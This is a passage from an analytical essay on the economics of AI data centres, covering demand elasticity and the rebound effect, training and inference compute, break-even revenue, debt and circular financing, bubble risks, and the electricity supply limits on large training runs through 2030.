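| European Union with the American θ | 1.98 | $109 billion | $45 billion | 1 |

In the Chinese example, value grows faster than energy use, but the market is too small to cover the cost of the best model, and any lesser model would also lose money. In the last example, energy use grows faster than value, but the market is so large that the developer still builds a frontier model. Competition makes energy costs matter more by reducing developers' margins, but Gui and Dai find that a strong enough market outweighs this effect too.

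The model shows what to measure, but the measurements are poor. Each region's λ rests on three yearly observations of AI investment and of scores on MMMU, a test that combines pictures and text. Other estimation methods can put China and Europe in the opposite category, although the United States stays in the same one. Investment is also a flawed stand-in for what customers would pay. If investors are too optimistic, λ will be too high, because the model treats their investment as demand.

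Gui and Dai also leave out costs other than energy. They say these costs would move the thresholds without changing the comparison between the exponents, but the move could be large. At $2 an hour for an H100 that draws 1,700 watts, as in the earlier example, chips would add about $380 billion to the American developer's costs, and the developer would build nothing. That result is too pessimistic, because the energy figures cover data centres in general, including work unrelated to AI. Still, a developer that can easily afford the electricity may not be able to afford the chips.

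### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Developers also keep reducing the compute needed for the same work, which might make much of the planned infrastructure unnecessary. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on AI tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023, across five tests of maths, science and games. Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and price competition. Google claims that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes this figure but warns that cheaper use may encourage more use.

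When greater efficiency makes a resource cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If total use of the resource rises despite the efficiency gain, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. OpenAI makes a similar case for its own infrastructure in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), arguing that more work becomes worth doing as useful intelligence gets cheaper.

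The effect of a better algorithm on total compute and spending depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the algorithm halves the compute needed for each task and the price halves with it, customers buy 2^ε times as many tasks. Total compute and total spending then both change by a factor of 2^(ε−1).

| Elasticity ε | Tasks bought when the price halves | Compute used when the price halves | Compute used after a tenfold fall |
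|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times | 1.07 times | 1.26 times |
| 1.42 | 2.68 times | 1.34 times | 2.63 times |

The figure of 1.42 comes from a simulated market in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), so it mainly reflects the modellers' assumptions about demand, although the paper describes its result as an empirical validation of the paradox.

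Demirer and colleagues used actual prices and found a price elasticity of demand just above one. They compared companies that sell access to the same model and change their prices from day to day. When one company cuts its price, some of its extra sales come from the others, so total demand must respond less to price than a single seller's sales do. They conclude that there is little scope for a Jevons paradox in the short run. The response could be much larger over several years, since a hospital won't redesign its record-keeping in response to a daily price change.

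Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the current market a "Classic Jevons Paradox" because compute is getting cheaper while total spending rises. But models have also improved. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of 2023's best performance fell about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed because they moved to more capable models. Much of the growth in spending may therefore come from new abilities rather than lower prices. If models got cheaper without improving, a price elasticity of demand near one would leave the demand for compute roughly flat.

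For now, there is no sign of a glut of computing power. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year. The June issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), said that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

The rebound is much weaker when only electricity efficiency improves. In the earlier example, an H100 costs $2.17 an hour to run, including $0.17 for electricity. If new chips needed half the power, the total cost would fall by only 4 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.42, customers would buy about 6 per cent more, and electricity use would still fall by 47 per cent. Where power limits the number of chips, however, operators would use the electricity they saved to run more of them.

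### Training runs and total compute in 2026

Each of OpenAI's whole-number GPT models used to require about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer. Instead, it probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models.

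In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of data. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by having it practise on problems whose answers they can check. Pre-training typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training until around September 2024, when researchers found better ways to scale up post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new methods could achieve the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost.

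OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments while it faced competitive pressure to release a model. The reduction in training compute was also unlikely to last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and every further increase would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted, before any GPT-6 model existed, that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

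The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run, but Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models since early 2025. The biggest models haven't always been the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much.

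Smaller training runs didn't reduce the demand for data centres. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that the run that produces a named model is only the last step, after many experiments and unreleased models. OpenAI's spending on all research and training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year of GPT-5. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

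A growing share of AI compute goes to running models for customers. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments in 2024. By 2025, OpenAI's split between research and inference was about even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic still spent more on training and research ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion) in 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate. The shift towards inference makes the case for building data centres depend less on scaling laws and more on the elasticity of demand, since paying customers can support a data centre even if the next training run disappoints.

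Neither kind of use can keep growing at the recent pace for long. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the total, and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

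### If better software does most of the work

Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth of effective compute to three factors. Each year, compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 11-fold. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and progress that would have taken ten years would take about 16.

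That calculation wrongly treats the three parts as independent. Developers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and Shulman attributes the recent speed of software progress partly to the extra compute and researchers that money brought into the field. Building less would probably slow software progress too.

The link would weaken if AI could do the research itself. Shulman thinks AI could improve its own software enough to multiply its abilities by several orders of magnitude before anyone had to build many more computers. He is unsure how strong this feedback would be and expects further expansion to need hardware eventually. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate its own research and development. Epoch AI argued in an earlier report that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results might hold back even millions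 of automated researchers.

If the software did improve that much, a data centre built to train transformative AI might turn out to be unnecessary, but one built to run it could become far more profitable. Suppose an AI lawyer brings in $100 an hour and needs 100 chips. Each chip then earns $1 an hour and costs $2.17, so nobody builds the data centre. Software that cut the number of chips needed by 99 per cent, to one, would let that chip earn up to $100 an hour, at least until competition lowered the price, and investors would then have a reason to buy chips.

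The same improvement would also get more work out of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If each could do one person's job around the clock, together they would supply the working hours of 88 million people, a small fraction of the world's 3.6 billion workers, and there would be good reason to build more. If the software then improved another hundredfold, the same chips could do the work of nearly nine billion people. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. At the upper end of these ranges, building more data centres would make sense only if people wanted far more mental work than the entire human workforce now does, and the economy had the machines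 and materials to use it.

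## Investment made before the returns arrive

Someone has to pay for a data centre before it can do any work, and a large potential return doesn't determine who will. Suppose a $100 billion project has a 10 per cent chance of producing something worth $2 trillion and otherwise produces nothing. The project is worth $200 billion on average, so a shareholder with plenty of other investments might take the bet. A bank would lose its loan nine times out of ten and earn only interest the tenth time, so it would have to charge 900 per cent interest to break even.

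Lenders look for projects that already have paying customers, or for a guarantee from a company rich enough to repay the loan if the project fails. They also require repayment on fixed dates, so a data centre can go bankrupt in its third year even if it would have been very profitable in its twelfth.

The equipment also ages before the returns arrive. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking gear, which generally last six years. The rest went into data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. These figures come from Alphabet's results, as quoted in *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald's (2026) regular tally of technology companies' spending. If transformative AI arrived in 2036, chips bought in 2026 would probably no longer be in use.

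### What $100 billion of data centres must earn

Alphabet's proportions allow a rough break-even calculation. Suppose a company puts $65 billion into equipment that lasts six years and $35 billion into buildings that last 20, and its investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. The equal yearly payment that returns a sum C over n years at a rate r is

payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This comes to $14.9 billion a year for the equipment and $4.1 billion for the buildings.

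The company would also have to cover running costs. If it spent all the equipment money on H100 chips at $30,000 each, it would have about 2.2 million of them. They would draw up to 3.7 GW, and their electricity would cost $3.2 billion a year at $0.10 per kWh. Staff, repairs and everything else might add $1.8 billion, though that figure is a guess. Running costs would then total $5 billion a year, and the company would need about $24 billion a year in revenue.

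| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $24.0 billion |
| Investors require 5 per cent | $20.6 billion |
| Investors require 15 per cent | $27.8 billion |
| Equipment is 80 per cent of the cost | $25.7 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $35.2 billion |

The 80 per cent figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026), an analysis of the company's prospectus. It hardly changes the answer. How long the chips last matters far more, even more than the interest rate. The earlier examples required more, 35 per cent of the capital each year, because they used GATE's faster depreciation.

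Assuming level revenue is generous, because computing gets cheaper every year. If the income that pays for the equipment fell by 20 per cent a year, the company would need $32 billion in the first year and $17 billion in the sixth. It would have to earn most of its money early, which is a problem if the most valuable AI comes late.

The $24 billion is also only what the data centre's owner needs. An AI developer that rents the site has researchers and salespeople to pay too. Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the September quarter, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At that ratio, a developer renting the whole site would need about $41 billion in sales. If customers were willing to spend $60 billion, one developer would comfortably cover its costs, but two developers that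 each rented a site and split the sales equally would get $30 billion apiece and both fall short.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent before the boom.

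If everything the four companies are buying in 2026 were like the $100 billion example, the owners would need about $175 billion a year to cover the cost. Developers would need roughly $300 billion in sales to pay them, and $1 trillion of building in 2027 would raise both amounts. These figures overstate what AI has to earn, because some of the spending is on Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and the machines that select advertisements.

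Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026). At that rate, the two companies together would bring in $108 billion a year, a bit more than a third of the $300 billion. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell AI, but adding their cloud revenue would count some money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among their biggest customers.

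Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Anthropic's come from its filing with the US securities regulator, though companies don't normally have interim results audited. OpenAI's quarterly revenue and $10.9 billion operating loss come from press reports about an investor presentation. The only audited accounts in public are leaked ones for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives their totals as $13.07 billion in revenue and a $20.92 billion operating loss.

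The newest revenue figure is the least certain because it comes from unnamed sources. They told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief had already said publicly that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

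Two flat months matter more when a company cannot easily cut its costs. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, the annual bill would be nearly four times its annualised revenue. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, according to Observer, with much of the spending spread over the years to 2045. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Tully examined seven of its contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value.

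Anthropic can afford a bad year. It had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and it roughly breaks even on operations. Its $104 billion net loss over nine months is mostly an accounting charge, recorded because a higher valuation made its convertible notes worth more to their holders. OpenAI says it also ended September with more than $130 billion, but it is losing over $10 billion a quarter. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, says investment could fall sharply if revenue disappoints.

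### Loans, leases and circular deals

At first, four of the biggest technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits, but that is getting harder. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, came to $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative for all except Microsoft. Bank of America expects capital expenditure of up to $1.163 trillion in 2027 and a shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

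Technology companies are filling the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, about the pace JPMorgan's strategists predicted when they forecast $1.5 trillion over five years (InvestmentNews, *AI's $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says*, 2025). Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale in June (Veiga, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026). Meta is seeking up to $95 billion (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO*, 2026).

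The Federal Reserve's latest stability report looks closely at data-centre finance for the first time, according to *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (The Irish Times, 2026). Seven large technology companies will have about $800 billion of AI-related debt by the end of the year. They have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. More than $1 trillion of this is leases that haven't started yet. The other $2 trillion or more is take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the service, and promises to make up the difference if a building or machine loses too much value.

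A small developer can borrow money it could never raise alone if a company with good credit agrees to rent its data centre for many years. The developer shows the lease to lenders, who pay for the construction. Meta, for example, is putting up only 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

The Fed says that the large companies might absorb losses that would otherwise spread to banks and funds, but that their own exposure to a downturn could be much greater than it appears from their balance sheets.

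Companies without such a tenant or other profits already pay more to borrow. CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, and some of its bonds yield 15 to 16 per cent (Diamandis, 2026, *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story*). In the break-even example, raising the required return from 10 to 15 per cent adds 16 per cent to the revenue needed. Elon Musk, whose own company builds data centres, claims that the debt markets have almost entirely closed to firms without substantial revenue from other business.

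If he is even partly right, construction depends heavily on income from search, advertising and shopping, and AI is hurting some of those businesses. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth in core* (2026) reports that Google earns less from searches in its AI Mode than from ordinary searches, and that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters. Alphabet's cloud sales more than doubled, so AI may still make up for the lost income.

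Suppliers are also financing their customers. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and other AI companies and lends them money, and they buy its chips, as NHPR explains in *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic's shares. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The European Central Bank has warned that such circular links make AI debt harder to understand, as Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'* reports.

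Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. This can be sensible if the developer later finds customers, and manufacturers in other industries also lend to their buyers. If the developer doesn't find customers, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future sales. Chip sales are therefore weaker evidence of demand than they look.

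Money from outside the circle is better evidence, and Anthropic receives a good deal of it. According to Tully, the number of businesses that each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

Governments have also helped. Besides the federal sites mentioned earlier, the AI Now Institute points to an April 2025 executive order in which the Trump administration expanded coal mining and cited the electricity needs of AI data centres as a justification. It also describes government purchasing as a way to secure demand, and likens the whole approach to an industry bailout. Cheaper energy and one large customer make a project easier to finance, but they are much weaker support than a promise to repay its lenders.

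### Too much investment or too little

In the week ending 20 November 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 10 per cent, its worst week since March 2020. Adam Sarhan, who runs a financial platform, told the news agency AFP that the bubble had "already deflated" and that the question was how far prices would fall. Three weeks earlier, Diamandis, a usually optimistic technology investor and writer, had described a slow deflation and said he expected the real correction later, perhaps as a 30 per cent fall in one day. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted that much of the computing equipment already paid for would sit unused in 2027.

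These people believe that companies have committed to their costs before knowing their revenue. The contracts and OpenAI's losses support this view. The fall in share prices is weaker evidence, because investors were also reacting to higher interest rates, turmoil in Nvidia's leadership and an election won by politicians who want to slow data-centre construction. Anthropic's shares dropped below their offer price soon after they began trading, then climbed to 45 per cent above it. If shares can move that much in a few weeks, their price on any one day is a poor guide to AI's long-run earnings.

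Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, calls AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and expects Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. He told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity required faster investment. Jassy has an interest in promoting this view, but his company is also spending its own money. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and doesn't sell chips, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion and adds, "They will need more." Potlogea and Ho go further and treat the gap between actual spending and GATE's $25 trillion as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

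Both sides could be right, because Potlogea and Ho count the benefit to everyone, while Sarhan counts what the owners can keep. If the $100 billion site did work worth $60 billion a year but competition held its revenue to $15 billion, society would want more sites like it, and the owner would still go bankrupt.

Hank Smith, an investment strategist at Haverford Trust, takes a middle position. He told NHPR that companies such as Meta and Apple are unlikely to fail as many internet firms did in 2000, but that investors may not see the returns they hope for. Current demand supports his view. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, and chip rental prices were rising in the spring. If the unused equipment Palihapitiya describes appears in 2027, those rental prices should fall.

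Economists also disagree about how much damage a crash would do, which matters for whether governments would step in to prevent one. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, told Columbia Business School, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." Jason Furman of Harvard doubts that even a halt to construction combined with a large fall in shares would necessarily cause a recession, partly because America imports much of the equipment. If he is right, the AI companies are not yet too big to fail. Flash.gr's *Γιατί αν σκάσει η επενδυτική «φούσκα» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης μπορεί να «γονατίσει»*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports Furman's view. It also reports that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates an immediate collapse would cause about $50 billion of losses on data-centre loans, which the financial system could bear, though he warns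 that the potential losses will grow if the borrowing continues.

### What railways and fibre left behind

Investors have lost fortunes on useful infrastructure before. In 1846 alone, the British Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new railway. Railway investment peaked the next year at around 7 per cent of national income, five times the share that Epoch AI finds for AI infrastructure in America. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. Yet passengers could still use the lines that were built, and by 1850 Britain had some 6,000 miles of railway, roughly three times as many as in 1843.

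The telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended in a similar way. Global Crossing laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans and across several continents, then filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company bought a majority stake the following year for $250 million. The old shareholders lost everything and the lenders recovered only a fraction of their money, but the cables kept carrying traffic. The Irish Times notes that much of the internet's real value, such as cloud computing and payment systems, came only after the crash.

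This gives the argument from economic pull some support, but data centres would leave less behind than railways or fibre networks did. A railway embankment lasts for generations, and a fibre cable can carry far more traffic decades later if someone replaces the equipment at each end. On Alphabet's proportions, 65 per cent of data-centre spending goes on equipment that lasts six years. If demand took ten years to catch up, the next owner would inherit a valuable building and grid connection but would have to replace all the chips.

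### A delay and a permanent stop

A crash would stop new construction long before it shut down existing data centres. The $100 billion site has to earn $24 billion a year to repay its builders, but it is worth running as long as it earns more than the $5 billion a year it costs to run. If it earned $12 billion a year, the builders would lose heavily, but a buyer who paid $30 billion for the site while it was nearly new could make a profit, because they would need only about $10.7 billion a year.

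Building could also resume without any change in demand. If customers would pay $15 billion a year for the site's computing, nobody would build another one for $24 billion a year. But if compute per dollar kept growing at the 1.5-fold a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and other costs stayed the same, a site with the same computing power built two to three years later would break even.

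The actual wait would probably be longer, because lenders who have just lost money are slow to return, and chipmakers, already cautious about expanding, might close production lines that take years to reopen. Even a three-year delay would upset forecasts for 2030, including the $200 billion cluster that Epoch AI expects a leading model to need by then, but it would barely weaken the claim that somebody will eventually build such a cluster.

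The stop would be permanent only if something other than the financing failed. If customers would pay only $8 billion a year for the site's computing, cheaper chips alone could never make the site profitable, because the building and running costs exceed $9 billion a year even without the chips. Either AI would have to become more useful or those other costs would have to fall. The largest of them is the building, followed by electricity.

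## Electricity supply

Electricity costs much less than the chips it runs, but developers can't always buy it where and when they need it. Worldwide, it is plentiful. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which uses figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA). AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of that. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add around 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, as Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports. Data centres now have a capacity of about 120 GW, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

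Data centres cluster in a few places. They use 5 per cent of the electricity in the United States, more than 20 per cent in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. A new solar farm in Spain cannot supply a data centre in Virginia, and neither can one in Texas if no power line connects them.

### Four ways to get power

Most data centres connect to the grid. The developer applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether the existing power plants, lines and transformers (which change the voltage) can carry the extra load. If they can't, the developer has to wait for an upgrade. According to *Power Access for AI*, by the American think tank CSIS, these studies assume that everything draws its maximum power at once, so they call for bigger upgrades and cause longer delays than a more flexible customer would need.

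In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a transformer could take up to two years to arrive and a US transmission line about ten years to complete. The average wait to connect a new power plant to the US grid had reached five years. The IEA says a transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables have doubled in three years. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large customers are waiting to connect, according to IEA figures reported by Infobae.

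A developer can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026), reports that Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Not every developer can do the same, because turbines are in high demand and new ones can take several years to arrive. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for turbines to power data centres rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Gas turbines also pollute the air, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in the Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's turbines.

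Gas plants also have trouble following an AI data centre's demand. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop work together, so the load can rise or fall sharply within moments. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA calls this one of the main challenges for on-site gas and expects developers to need batteries to smooth out the swings.

The quickest way to get a lot of power may be to buy it from an existing plant. Amazon has a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania. Two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs, and tried to limit the deal to 300 MW. Few plants could support many such deals. Epoch AI counted at least 27 U.S. plants with a capacity above 2.5 GW, and their owners have probably promised much of the output to other buyers.

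Technology companies also sign contracts to buy power from plants that haven't been built yet. They accounted for about 40 per cent of the renewable power that companies contracted for in 2025. Their conditional agreements for small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026. These contracts help developers borrow, but they don't shorten the queue for a grid connection.

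A developer can divide a training run among several sites. Each site works on its own part of a batch of data, and the sites need to exchange results only after finishing the batch. Epoch AI calculated that even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre around the United States, the signals for each exchange would take only 0.11 seconds. Moving the data through a single present-day network switch would take longer, about 5 seconds, but developers could use many switches at once. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a later study that planned a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites. The researchers still expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before trying such a run.

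| Source of power | Wait | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection that needs a transformer | Up to 2 years in 2024 | Manufacturers' backlog |
| Grid connection that needs a transmission line | 4 to 10 years | Permits and local politics |
| New gas plant on site | Under 2 years to build, but several years if turbines are on order | Turbines, pipelines and air-quality permits |
| Existing plant | Little construction | Few plants with power to spare |
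| Several sites | As long as the slowest site takes | Coordination, and power at every site |

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI reached its figure of 6 GW for a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 by scaling up the 27 MW used for Llama 3.1 405B. The new run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that again, and the run to last three times as long. Before rounding, the power required is then

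27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

The last factor, training for three times as long as Llama's 72 days, is the easiest for a developer to change. That would take about seven months, and a company racing its rivals may not want to wait that long. Finishing in 72 days would require 17 GW.

Epoch AI estimated that a developer could get 1 to 5 GW for a single campus, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP. It looked at northern Virginia, where nearly 300 data centres had connections for 5 GW in total and might have 10 GW by 2030. The head of NextEra, America's largest utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find, though OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a 5 GW campus.

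For a run across several sites, it worked down from the capacity of all American data centres:

| Step | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Capacity of all US data centres in 2024 | 40 GW |
| Capacity in 2030, growing 15 per cent a year | 90 GW |
| Needed in 2030 for work other than AI | 60 GW |
| Left for AI | 30 GW |
| Largest company's share of that (33 per cent) | 10 GW |
| Share of the company's power that one run could use (80 per cent) | 8 GW |

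The power available for the largest AI training run depends heavily on how fast capacity grows, because AI gets only what is left after all other uses. If capacity grew by 10 per cent a year, 11 GW would be left for AI, of which the largest run could use 3 GW. At 20 per cent, the largest run could use 16 GW. Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW to allow for this and other uncertainties.

Epoch AI's central estimate was that chip production would allow a training run of 9×10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times as large as the run it considered likely to be possible. It therefore expected developers to reach the limit on power first.

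### The estimate and the sites of late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre in operation in November 2026. Its computers have about 1,037 MW, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI now assumes add about 20 per cent at Amazon's sites, bring the total to about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 included these overheads, so a developer has reached the bottom of the range four years early.

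The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 MW for its computers in 2028, or 2.7 GW with cooling. If the record for a single site then doubled by the end of 2030, it would reach 5.4 GW, close to what the 2×10²⁹ FLOP run needs. That seems plausible, because the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Some sites do run late. In 2025, Epoch AI expected five of them to pass 1 GW, including cooling, between January and July 2026. By November, New Carlisle and xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 MW for its computers, had clearly passed 1 GW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW, or about 1 GW with cooling. Microsoft's Fayetteville and Meta's Prometheus were smaller than Abilene and had probably missed their dates. But about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so near misses are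 uncertain. A delay of a few months also makes little difference to a forecast for 2030.

The estimate for several sites now looks too low. It implied that AI data centres in North America would grow by 47 per cent a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW by then. Even if only half of that was in the United States, the American total was more than twice the forecast for North America. OpenAI's Stargate project alone should exceed 9 GW across seven American sites by 2029, so a single developer might have about as much power that year as Epoch AI's central estimate allowed for 2030.

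Training runs have grown more slowly than data centers. Ostrovsky puts recent leading runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. They would have to grow more than fivefold a year to reach 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2030, which is faster than the trend Epoch AI started from. A lack of power doesn't seem to be the reason, since the sites could support much larger runs. Developers have found other uses for their compute, as they did with GPT-5.

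It is less clear whether power is the first limit on total compute. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* lists power equipment, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as the worst bottlenecks, and says they "moderate our outlook" for electricity use.

### Can money shorten the wait?

Epoch AI argues that developers can afford to build their own power supply. A gas plant that captures 95 per cent of its carbon would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt, or roughly $4,000 for each H100 chip, plus about $2,000 per chip to run. The total is 20 per cent of the chip's $30,000 price. By 2030, a dollar should buy chips that do eight times as many calculations, and each calculation should need a quarter of the power, so each dollar spent on chips will need twice as much power. The cost of power then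 rises to 40 per cent of the cost of the chips.

Most of the construction cost in that example comes from carbon capture, which nobody has used at this scale. Without it, a plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, and power would add about 12 per cent to the cost of the chips in 2024 and 24 per cent in 2030. A developer that can afford the chips can probably afford either kind of plant.

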